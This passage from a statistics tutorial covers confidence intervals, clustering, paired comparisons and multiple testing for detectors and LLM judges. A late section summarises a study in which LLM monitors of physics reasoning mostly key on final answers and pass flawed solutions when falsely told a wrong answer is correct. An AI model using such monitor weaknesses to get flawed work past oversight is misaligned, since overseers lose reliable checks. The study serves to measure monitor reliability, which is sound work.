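So even if the passages were independent, a perfect record on 495 of them would be compatible with an FPR of 0.74%, or 148 false accusations among 20,000 honest authors. (The rule of thumb from the section on fixed false positive rates, 3/n, gives 0.6% because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side instead of 2.5% on each.) The subgroup in the last row is so small that Pangram's true miss rate on such text could be a third or nearly two thirds.

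The exact interval has at least 95% coverage, but it is often wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. They also found that its coverage can drop sharply when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1, so the exact interval is safer for claiming that an FPR is below some limit.

Advice on using the normal interval for language model evaluations differs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for evaluations with many questions. The paper also recommends adjusting for related questions, running models several times per question, comparing models question by question, and calculating the number of questions needed in advance. Most of its examples apply the formulas to invented results, so they don't test how often the intervals contain the true score.

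Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the justification for using the bell curve.) They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one did well at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

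The normal interval is worse for detectors than that average suggests. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over all accuracies, but a useful detector has an FPR near 0, where the normal interval is at its worst. Their advice to avoid it with fewer than a few hundred items is not cautious enough for a low FPR, as the example with 592 items shows. The interval's reliability depends more on the number of false alarms than on the number of negatives.

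### 495 passages from 99 authors

The intervals above treat Epoch's 495 human passages as independent. But Epoch took five from each of 99 authors, and acknowledges that passages by the same author aren't fully independent.

A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each author contributes m passages and the correlation between verdicts on two passages by the same author is ρ, then

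effective number of passages = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here is how the upper limit for Pangram and GPTZero depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of passages | Upper limit on the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 0.74% |
| 0.2 | 275 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 165 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 99 | 3.7% |

We can't estimate ρ for these two detectors from the human passages, because both detectors gave every passage the same verdict. The last row is still a safe limit for any ρ if the authors are a random sample. None of the 99 authors had a flagged passage, so the exact upper limit on the share of authors who would have at least one of five passages flagged is 3.7%. The FPR per passage can't be higher than that share, and equals it only if the detector flags all five passages by each of those authors. But Epoch chose well-known writers, so even 3.7% isn't a safe limit for students.

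Clustering may affect the miss rates because all three models imitated the same 99 authors. If one author's style is hard to detect, all three imitations of it may be. Epoch's claim that clustering has no effect, because each machine-written passage is a separate generation, is therefore doubtful.

When a detector has made some errors, we can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Miller recommends the cluster-robust standard error. For an FPR, we compare the number of flags each author received with the number expected from the overall FPR:

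standard error = √(sum over authors of (flags received − flags expected)²) / n

OriginalityAI flagged 19 passages, so we expect 0.19 flags for an author with five passages. If the 19 flags fell on 19 different authors, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points, slightly below the 0.9 points we get by treating passages as independent. But 16 of the flags were on fiction, two on blogs and one on scientific writing, so they could have come from as few as six authors. If three of the fiction authors had five flags each, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and the interval would run from about 0.4% to 7.3% instead of 2.1% to 5.5%.

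Another method is to resample by author. The evaluator draws 99 authors at random with replacement, keeps all five passages by each one drawn, and calculates the FPR. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This is a version of the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. It also works for metrics that have no simple formula for the interval.

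Clustering can have a large effect in other evaluations. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Neither method works well with few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each template. When the problems came from 100 different templates, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, still too low. On a programming benchmark,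 intervals from resampling by software project had 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two projects and 0% when they came from one, because every resample was then identical.

Qiu estimated ρ from other data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For the accuracy of single answers, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. An evaluator with passages from only a few authors could estimate ρ from an earlier test of the same detector. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian model of the clusters, which was the only method with correct coverage at every size in their simulations. But they generated the data from the model that this method assumes, which favoured it.

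### An interval for J

J is the difference between two rates. If the positives and negatives are separate samples, the chance errors in TPR and FPR are independent, so we add their variances. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives,

standard error of J = √(TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀)

Suppose a detector flags 160 of 200 positives and 40 of 200 negatives. TPR is 0.80, FPR is 0.20 and J is 0.60. Each rate contributes 0.16/200, or 0.0008, to the variance of J, so the standard error is √0.0016, or 0.04. The 95% normal interval is 0.60 ± 0.078, or 0.52 to 0.68.

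This interval has the same faults as the normal interval for one rate. Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods for the difference between two independent rates in 1998. As the CBU statistics Wiki summarises, he found the normal interval biased when the difference is close to 0 or ±1 and recommended a method that combines two Wilson intervals. NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a software manual, gives the formulas. For J, they amount to this:

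1. Calculate Wilson intervals for TPR and FPR. In the example, they are 0.739 to 0.850 and 0.150 to 0.261.
2. For the lower limit of J, combine the distance from TPR down to its lower limit with the distance from FPR up to its upper limit. Both are 0.061, so the lower limit is 0.60 − √(0.061² + 0.061²), or 0.51.
3. For the upper limit, use the other two distances. Both are 0.050, so the upper limit is 0.60 + √(0.050² + 0.050²), or 0.67.

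The interval for balanced accuracy is half as wide, from 0.76 to 0.84.

Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's method but didn't test it because, they say, it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. This is a minor obstacle, since *Newcombe hybrid score CI 2x2* is a ready-made function in the programming language R, and PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* describes several packages with similar functions. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian alternative draws thousands of values for each rate from its probability distribution given the data, then subtracts one rate's values from the other's. In the example above, it gives almost the same interval.

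The choice of method hardly matters with 200 items in each class, but it matters a lot with ten negatives. GPT-5 mini scored a J of 1 on Android apps. Assuming 100 obfuscated apps and ten clean ones, the normal interval for that score has zero width, while Newcombe's runs from 0.72 to 1.00. Even Newcombe's interval is too narrow, because the obfuscated versions all came from the same few apps.

The formula for independent samples is also wrong for matched pairs, such as PrimeVul's vulnerable and fixed functions. A detector that flags one member of a pair is more likely to flag the other, so the chance errors in TPR and FPR partly cancel out in J. With n pairs, the right formula uses the shares of correct and reversed pairs:

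standard error of J = √((P-C + P-R − J²)/n)

GPT-4 labeled 73 of PrimeVul's 564 test pairs correctly and 47 in reverse, which gives a J of 0.046 with a standard error of 0.019 and a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.08.

### Planning the number of positives and negatives

An evaluator can use the formula for J before collecting any data. For an interval of J ± h with the same number of positives and negatives, each class needs

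n = 1.96² × (TPR(1 − TPR) + FPR(1 − FPR)) / h²

If we expect a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 and want an interval of ±0.05, we need 492 positives and 492 negatives. If we have no estimate of the rates, we can assume the worst case, in which both are 0.5, and we then need 769 of each. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many examples.

If every item costs the same, the standard error is smallest when the numbers of positives and negatives are in the ratio √(TPR(1 − TPR)) to √(FPR(1 − FPR)). The class with the rate closer to one half should be larger. Here are three ways to divide 400 items for a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05:

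| Positives | Negatives | 95% interval for J |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | ±0.126 |
| 200 | 200 | ±0.063 |
| 259 | 141 | ±0.061 |

An equal split is almost as good as the best one, and it doesn't require a guess about the rates. The first row is what a random sample would give if 10% of items were positive. Its interval is twice as wide because having only 40 positives limits its precision. If positives cost more than negatives, the best ratio of positives to negatives is the best ratio at equal costs divided by the square root of the cost ratio. In this example, an almost equal split is best when a positive costs four times as much as a negative.

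The FPR can be uncertain even when J has a narrow confidence interval. With seven false alarms on 141 negatives, the Wilson interval for the FPR is 2.4% to 9.9%, so the number of false accusations in use could vary by a factor of four. An evaluator who cares about precision at a low base rate needs many more negatives than the split that is best for estimating J would include.

When items come in clusters, adding items from new sources narrows the confidence interval more than adding the same number from existing sources. If ρ is 0.2, Epoch's 495 passages carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. Doubling the number of passages per author would raise that effective sample size to about 354, while doubling the number of authors would raise it to 550.

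Running a detector several times on each item can also narrow the interval if its verdicts vary between runs. The evaluator first averages the verdicts for each item and treats that average as one observation. Counting every run as a separate item would make the interval too narrow. In Miller's example, where a model's chance of answering a question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1, four runs per question halve the variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

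### F1, MCC and AUROC

When all four cells of the confusion matrix contain plenty of items, the delta method gives a good approximate confidence interval for F1 and MCC, which aren't simple averages or differences of rates. It calculates how much the metric changes when each count changes slightly, then combines the effects.

In the example with 160 true positives and 40 false positives, F1 is 0.80. One more true positive would raise F1 by 0.003, and one more false positive would lower it by 0.002. Each count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 5.7. The standard error of F1 is therefore √((5.7 × 0.003)² + (5.7 × 0.002)²), or 0.020, which gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.84. MCC equals J in this example, and the delta method gives it the same standard error as J, 0.04.

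The delta method breaks down when a count is close to zero, for the same reason as the normal interval. MCC is also unstable when a detector flags nearly everything. If a detector flags all 200 positives and 199 of 200 negatives, its MCC is 0.05, but that value depends on the single unflagged item.

The usual alternative is a bootstrap stratified by class, which resamples positives only from positives and negatives only from negatives. Stratifying matters when the evaluator chose the number of each, because otherwise the base rate would vary between resamples and change F1 and MCC. But the bootstrap can't recreate errors that aren't in the data, so a detector with no false alarms has none in any resample. In the MCC example, MCC is undefined in 37% of resamples because they omit the single unflagged negative.

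Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely in small samples. They prefer a Bayesian method that draws plausible values for the shares of items in the four cells of the confusion matrix and calculates F1 for each draw. This suits a random sample, where the number of positives also varies by chance. If the evaluator fixed the number of positives, drawing TPR and FPR separately and holding the base rate constant is better. The Bayesian method never gives an interval of zero width, but its prior can affect the result. For example, if the prior treats every FPR as equally likely, the average estimate of FPR after no false alarms on ten negatives is still 1/12, or about 8%.

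For AUROC, the standard choice is the DeLong method, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988. It calculates the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and the share of positives that outscore each negative. Then

standard error of AUROC = √(variance of the first shares / n₁ + variance of the second shares / n₀)

In the earlier example with four positives and five negatives, the positives outscore 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4 of the negatives, and the negatives are outscored by 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1 of the positives. Both sets of shares average 0.80, which is the AUROC. Their variances are 0.080 and 0.044, so the standard error is √(0.080/4 + 0.044/5), or 0.17. The 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 1.13, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

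Calculating the interval on the scale of ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)) and converting it back gives a range of 0.33 to 0.97. This keeps the limits between 0 and 1, but it fails if every positive scores higher than every negative, because the DeLong standard error is then zero. The method also assumes independent items, so an evaluator with several texts per author should resample by author instead.

### A detection rate at an estimated threshold

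TPR at a fixed FPR has two sources of chance error. One is the limited number of positives. The other is the threshold, which the evaluator has to estimate from a limited number of negatives. If s is the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen FPR, then approximately

standard error = √(TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + s² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀)

ROC curves are often steep at low FPRs, so the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations and means 2 standard deviations apart. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR is 37% and the curve's slope is about 14. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, treating the threshold as known gives an interval of ±4 percentage points, but the correct interval is about ±13.

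A bootstrap that recalculates the threshold in every resample is still misleading when there are few negatives. With 50 negatives, an FPR of at most 1% allows no false alarms, so the threshold is the highest negative score. About 64% of resamples include that negative and have the same threshold. The rest have a lower one, which catches at least as many positives. No resample can have a higher threshold, although a new set of negatives easily could. The bootstrap interval therefore leaves out the outcomes in which a higher threshold would make the detector do worse.

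It is better to fix the threshold on separate calibration negatives, as described in the section on detectors that output a number. TPR and FPR on the test set are then ordinary rates, and each gets a Wilson or exact interval. These intervals describe the detector at that threshold and don't show how it would do if someone repeated the calibration.

### Why the largest J is too high

If an evaluator tries many thresholds and reports the largest J on the test set, the result is too high on average. The measured J at the truly best threshold is correct on average. The largest measured J is never lower than that, and it is higher whenever another threshold happens to score better on the test set.

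With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the largest J across thresholds for uninformative scores averages about 0.08, but it is at least 0.17 in about one test set in 18. Newcombe's interval around such a value is too high because it is centred on an inflated estimate. Bootstrapping the largest J makes this worse, because choosing the best threshold again in each resample adds more upward bias, so the average over resamples is even higher than the original value.

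The same bias affects any choice made on the test set, including the choice of prompt or model. GPT-5 mini's J of 1.00 on Android apps was the best of 162 combinations. A combination with a true FPR of 20% has an 11% chance of flagging none of ten clean apps, so an observed FPR of zero isn't surprising among that many combinations.

The remedy is to choose the threshold, prompt and model on one set of items and calculate J on another, where Newcombe's interval works as usual. If there are too few items for two sets, the evaluator can use cross-validation, which means splitting the items into, say, five parts, choosing the threshold on four, applying it to the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for testing. All texts by one author should stay in the same part, or the detector may benefit from a threshold tuned to the authors in the test part. An interval from cross-validation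 is approximate, because the five thresholds come from overlapping data.

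## Comparing two detectors on the same items

Evaluators often want to know whether one detector is better than another. If they have tested both on the same items, they can answer this much more precisely than the two detectors' separate confidence intervals suggest. Here are invented results for two detectors, A and B, on 200 positives and 200 negatives:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
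|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 152 | 8 | 18 | 22 |
| Negatives | 30 | 10 | 6 | 154 |

Detector A flags 160 positives and 40 negatives, like the example detector in the previous section, so its J is again 0.60. Detector B flags 170 positives and 36 negatives, so its J is 0.85 − 0.18 = 0.67.

### Overlapping intervals don't show that two detectors are equal

The 95% normal interval for J is 0.52 to 0.68 for A and 0.60 to 0.74 for B. The overlap doesn't show that B's lead is just luck. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists that inference as a common misreading.

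Two 95% intervals overlap unless the difference between the scores is larger than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), where SE is the standard error. If the detectors had been tested on separate items, a difference would be significant at the 5% level once it exceeded 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When the standard errors are equal, requiring the intervals not to overlap therefore demands a difference 41% larger than necessary. In simulations of independent samples, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking 84% intervals for overlap comes closest to a 5% test. A and B would need 59% intervals because they were tested on the same items.

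*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, notes that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. This also holds for normal-approximation intervals for two detectors scored on the same items, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors.

Two detectors with the same score can also differ in whether their lead over a third is statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two language models had the same accuracy on one dataset. One led a rival system by 4.0 percentage points and the other by 4.3, but only the 4.0-point lead had an interval that excluded zero. The 4.3-point lead varied more from item to item.

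### The interval for the difference

If we treat A's and B's results as independent, the standard error of the difference in J is √(0.040² + 0.037²), or 0.055, and the 95% interval is −0.04 to 0.18. This interval is too wide because both detectors were scored on the same items. If the test set contains unusually easy positives, both detectors will catch more of them, and the difference between their TPRs will hardly change.

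To take this into account, we calculate a difference d for each positive: B's verdict minus A's, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. The value of d is 1 for the 18 positives that only B flagged, −1 for the 8 that only A flagged, and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 10/200, or 0.05, which is the difference in TPR. Since d² is 1 whenever the detectors disagree, its mean is the share of disagreements, 26/200. The variance of d is the mean of d² minus the square of the mean of d. If only A flags a of the n₁ positives and only B flags b of them, then

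variance of the difference in TPR = [(a + b)/n₁ − ((b − a)/n₁)²] / n₁

The same formula works for the negatives, and we add the two variances as we did for a single detector's J:

- positives: (0.13 − 0.0025) / 200 = 0.00064
- negatives: (0.08 − 0.0004) / 200 = 0.00040

The standard error of the difference in J is therefore √0.00104, or 0.032, and the interval is 0.07 ± 0.063, or about 0.01 to 0.13. Without pairing, we'd need nearly three times as many items for an interval this narrow. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, also found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed in all 40 comparisons between open-weight language models, by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4 (median 2.15).

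The choice of formula can change whether a difference is significant. Silveira and colleagues compare two tuberculosis tests, ELISA and ELISPOT, on 227 people with the disease and 258 without it. ELISPOT's J is higher by 0.052. Among people with the disease, 11 tested positive only on ELISPOT and 1 only on ELISA. Among people without it, 4 tested positive only on ELISPOT and 6 only on ELISA. The formula above gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes zero. Silveira and colleagues adjust for pairing indirectly, through a coefficient of agreement, and get −0.02 to 0.13, so they report no significant difference. The narrower interval is more convincing because it uses the counts of disagreements, which measure the effect of pairing directly.

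Pairing helps little if the detectors' errors are unrelated. If A's and B's verdicts were independent within each class, we'd expect them to disagree on 58 positives and about 62 negatives instead of 26 and 16, and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. Errors can be unrelated when the detectors work in very different ways or when many of the errors are random. Pairing may not help even when overall agreement is high, because two accurate detectors agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. If the detectors tend to fail on different items, the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one, but it's still the right one to report.

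The formula is also unreliable when the detectors disagree on very few items. If they agree on every item, it gives an interval of zero width. The Bonett-Price interval avoids this by adding one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of items. Applied to both classes, it gives 0.004 to 0.135 for B's lead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this interval for paired yes-or-no results on fewer than 100 items. In the paper's simulations, the interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired evaluations.

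All of these methods need each detector's verdict on each item. If developers publish only totals, others have to use an unpaired comparison, which the software library *evalci* (2026) includes for this reason.

### Testing each error rate

McNemar's test checks whether two detectors differ in one error rate. If A and B had the same true TPR, each positive on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either, like a coin flip. The evidence is therefore how far the 18–8 split is from even. The simplest version of the test calculates

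z = (18 − 8) / √(18 + 8) = 1.96

and looks up the p-value on a bell curve. The exact version uses coin-flip probabilities instead. It doubles the chance of 8 or fewer heads in 26 flips. The mid-p version is the same, except that it counts only half the probability of getting exactly 8.

| Version | p-value for TPR (18 and 8) | p-value for FPR (10 and 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.050 | 0.32 |
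| Mid-p | 0.052 | 0.33 |
| Exact | 0.076 | 0.45 |

The mid-p version is a good default because the exact version makes real differences harder to detect. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated how often each version would wrongly find a difference in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With a nominal rate of 5%, the exact version's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p version came closer to 5% without exceeding it. The bell-curve version exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

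Neither test gives clear evidence of a difference between A and B, but the interval for the difference in J excludes zero (p = 0.03). Both of B's error rates are slightly lower, and the difference in J is the sum of these two differences.

*Compbdt* (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020) describes a joint test of whether two detectors differ in either rate, in any direction. The test divides each squared difference by its variance and adds the results. For A and B, this gives 3.92 + 1.01 = 4.93, with p = 0.085. The test is less sensitive when one detector is slightly better on both rates, but it can detect a difference between detectors with the same J, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HALLMARK, where one had both a higher TPR and a higher FPR. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, since picking the smallest of several p-values afterwards makes false findings more likely.

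### Resampling, AUROC and a fixed false positive rate

For metrics without a simple formula, such as the difference between two F1 scores or MCCs, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 positives with replacement and keep both detectors' verdicts on each one.
2. Do the same with the negatives.
3. Calculate both scores and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the differences.

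If several items share a source, the evaluator should again draw whole sources. When each source contains only positives or only negatives, the evaluator can still draw separately for each class. When a source contains both, such as a vulnerable function and its repaired version, its items have to be drawn together.

The paired bootstrap needs a reasonably large test set. Kotawala found that it worked well with 500 items, and Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no results were still too narrow with 100 items.

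For AUROC, the DeLong method has a paired version. It uses the formula from the previous section, but replaces each item's share with the difference between its shares under the two detectors.

In the earlier example with four positives and five negatives, AUROC was 0.80. A second detector that gives the same scores, except that the third positive moves above the highest negative, has an AUROC of 0.85. The share of negatives ranked below each positive changes by 0, 0, 0.2 and 0, and the share of positives ranked above each negative changes by 0.25, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The paired standard error of the difference in AUROC is 0.07, compared with 0.23 if we treat the two AUROCs as independent.

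Comparing TPRs at a fixed FPR requires resampling the calibration negatives as well as the test items. In each repetition, the evaluator resamples the calibration negatives, uses them to set both detectors' thresholds, and applies those thresholds to a resampled set of test items. Using the same calibration negatives for both detectors lets some of the error in the thresholds cancel out. As described in the previous section, this bootstrap still underestimates the uncertainty in a threshold set by only a few negatives.

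If the thresholds are already fixed, McNemar's test on the positive items in the test set is enough to compare TPRs. The evaluator should also compare the FPRs, since one detector may catch more positives only because its threshold turned out to be more lenient than intended.

### Repeated runs, missing verdicts and doubtful labels

A language model may give a different verdict when we run it again on the same item, so some disagreements between A and B could be random. We can estimate how many by running each detector twice and counting how often its two verdicts differ.

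Suppose each detector, run twice, gives different verdicts on 12 of the 200 positives and 8 of the 200 negatives. If a detector flags an item with probability r, two runs differ with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. Randomness between runs therefore adds 0.03 per detector to the variance of d among positives and 0.02 among negatives. Across both detectors, it accounts for 0.06 of the total variance of 0.13 among positives and 0.04 of the total of 0.08 among negatives.

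As with a single detector, averaging several runs reduces only this part of the variance. With five runs of each detector, the interval for the difference in J would narrow from ±0.063 to ±0.049, and no number of runs could narrow it below ±0.045.

Missing verdicts can break the pairing. If A answers 390 items and B answers a different 380, comparing their scores on the items each one answered mixes differences in skill with differences in item difficulty. One can either keep every item and apply the same abstention rule to both detectors, or compare them only on items that both answered. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) counts missing answers as wrong when comparing accuracy, but when comparing how much answers depend on the order of the options, it uses only questions with usable answers under both of the methods being compared.

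Comparing two detectors only on the items both answered is fair to both, but the result may not apply to the items left out. The evaluator should report how many items were left out and how much including them could change the difference between the detectors.

Wrong labels are another source of error, especially if a language model supplied them. Arawjo found that tests run directly on a judge's scores can show differences that don't exist. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement between the judge and human raters reduced this risk but didn't eliminate it.

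### Ranking many detectors

Ten detectors make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, we'd still expect about two of the 45 differences to be significant at the 5% level. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared 253 pairs of evaluators that had predicted the outcomes of 30 business projects, and found 96 significant differences at the 10% level. Luck alone would produce about 25, so many of the 96 are probably real, but we can't tell which ones from the count.

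The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and is at least as powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, six comparisons in one set of tests were significant before Holm's correction and three afterwards.

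If B's lead over A were the strongest of three planned comparisons, its p-value of 0.03 would miss the required threshold of 0.017. The Šidák interval for the lead would run from −0.01 to 0.15. Šidák intervals are wide enough that all three would contain their true values about 95% of the time.

Some studies use too few datasets for any result to stay significant after this kind of correction. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) made six comparisons between methods, using one pair of scores from each of six datasets. Even if one method wins on all six datasets, the p-value can't be lower than 2/2⁶, or 0.031. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of six p-values by six, which gives 0.19. Such a study needs more datasets or an analysis of individual items to find a significant difference.

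Bonferroni and Holm are also stricter than necessary when all the detectors share the same items, because the differences between detectors are correlated. The Romano-Wolf method estimates these correlations by resampling, and Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more items.

A ranking should show how uncertain each position is. With intervals corrected for all pairs, a detector's best possible rank is one plus the number of detectors significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of detectors minus the number significantly worse. If our detector is one of ten, with one significantly better and five significantly worse, it ranks between second and fifth.

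Kotawala shows that neighbouring ranks can be unreliable even on a large benchmark. He calls a gap resolved if the benchmark is large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. This requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96 for significance. B's lead over A is 2.2 standard errors, so it is significant but not resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved.

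When Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject, six gaps were unresolved, including one of 6.6 percentage points between fourth and fifth place. That gap came mostly from particular subjects, so it could have been much smaller with a different mix.

### A study of monitors that check reasoning

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., September 2026) uses many of these methods to study whether language models can find errors in other models' reasoning. Three models each answered 79 difficult physics questions, for 237 written solutions. Physicists and AI models reviewed the solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. In the final labels, 107 solutions had at least one false step and 130 had none. Eight monitors then judged each solution with and without access to the correct final answer.

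The main detection metric was balanced accuracy, because it accounts for false positives as well as catches. Without the answer, deepseek-v4flash caught 97% of the flawed solutions, more than any other monitor, but it flagged 94.5% of all solutions, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.525 (J = 0.05).

Showing the monitors the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796 (J from 0.27 to 0.59). This doesn't show that they got better at checking reasoning, because a chance-corrected metric removes the reward for guessing but can still reward a shortcut. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution with a wrong final answer would score 0.888. When monitors saw the correct answer, their recall rose by 30 percentage points on flawed solutions with wrong answers but fell by 8 points on the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers (interval −20 to +3).

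Yeadon and colleagues tested this directly in a paired experiment on 82 solutions with wrong answers. They told seven of the monitors that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro then passed 59 solutions that it had flagged when shown the true answer, and flagged none that it had passed before. The seven monitors' flag rate fell by an average of 66 percentage points, with an interval of 60 to 71.

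The three solutions to each question share its difficulty, so the researchers resampled questions instead of solutions. In the paired experiment, they also compared conditions only on solutions with a valid verdict in both. This restriction mattered most for Claude Fable 5 in a second experiment, which used 50 correct solutions and falsely told the monitors that a different answer was right. Fable 5 had valid verdicts in both conditions for only 38 solutions. It newly flagged 26 of these and withdrew one flag, so its flag rate rose by 66 percentage points. If its verdicts on the other 12 had stayed the same, the rise would have been 50 points, so the missing verdicts don't change the conclusion.

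The intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. They don't show how another monitor would behave, because Yeadon and colleagues selected the monitors themselves. They also leave out random variation in the answers of Kimi K3, which ran once at a setting that makes its answers vary, and any changes that companies made to their models between conditions. They don't account for errors in the labels either, and the two groups of reviewers agreed on whether a solution had an error only 79% of the time.

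The results also show that a detector can be clearly better than chance without being clearly better than another detector. Without the answer, Llama 3.3 70B had a J of 0.19 and Qwen3-32B had a J of 0.06. If we treat the solutions as independent, the intervals are 0.07 to 0.32 for Llama and −0.07 to 0.18 for Qwen, so Llama is clearly better than chance and Qwen may not be. But the unpaired interval for the difference between them is −0.04 to 0.31, which includes zero. To get a paired interval, we'd need to know how many solutions only one of the two flagged.

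### Four possible results

The interval for B's lead over A is 0.01 to 0.13, which is entirely above zero, so B is probably better on items like these. But the lead could be too small to matter. If B costs ten times as much as A and a team would switch only for an improvement of at least 0.05, the team can't tell from this test whether to switch.

**The interval includes zero but is narrow.** Suppose two other detectors, tested on the same 2,000 positives and 2,000 negatives, disagree about as often as A and B. If their difference in J is 0.005, the 95% interval is −0.02 to 0.03. Whether we can call the detectors equivalent depends on the equivalence margin, the largest difference we're willing to ignore.

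The usual test for equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.02, so the test shows equivalence for a margin of 0.05 but not for one of 0.01. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, based on the consequences of errors.

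If a team wants to replace an expensive detector with a cheaper one, it only needs a non-inferiority test, which aims to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Separate margins for TPR and FPR are best, because J could remain acceptable even after a large fall in TPR if FPR also fell enough to offset it. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes tests that check both at once.

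**The interval includes zero and is wide.** With only 50 positives and 50 negatives, the same rates as in the original example would give a difference of 0.07 with an interval of −0.06 to 0.20. B could be much better than A or slightly worse. This means the test was too small to tell the detectors apart, not that they are equal.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ in J, each class needs about

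n = 7.85 × (variance of d among positives + variance of d among negatives) / δ²

For a difference of 0.07 and the variances in our example, that is 332 items per class, compared with 953 for an unpaired comparison. Showing equivalence can take more than the paired comparison's 332. If A and B were truly equal and disagreed this often, we'd need about 720 items per class for an 80% chance of showing that they're within 0.05 of each other.

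Kotawala points out that several standard sample-size calculators are designed for unpaired comparisons and give the number of items per group. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gives only about half the items needed.

**J is better but precision is worse.** Suppose a third detector, C, flags 196 of the 200 positives and 60 of the 200 negatives. Its J is 0.68, compared with 0.60 for A. If only C flags 37 positives and 22 negatives, and only A flags one positive and two negatives, the interval for C's lead is 0.01 to 0.15. But among 1,000 items with a base rate of 10%, the two detectors would produce these flags:

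| Detector | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| C | 98 | 270 | 27% |

Changing the base rate wouldn't reverse this order, because the detector with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR always has the higher precision. That ratio is 4.0 for A and 3.3 for C. At this base rate, C finds 18 more positives and raises 90 more false alarms, so C is the better choice only if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.
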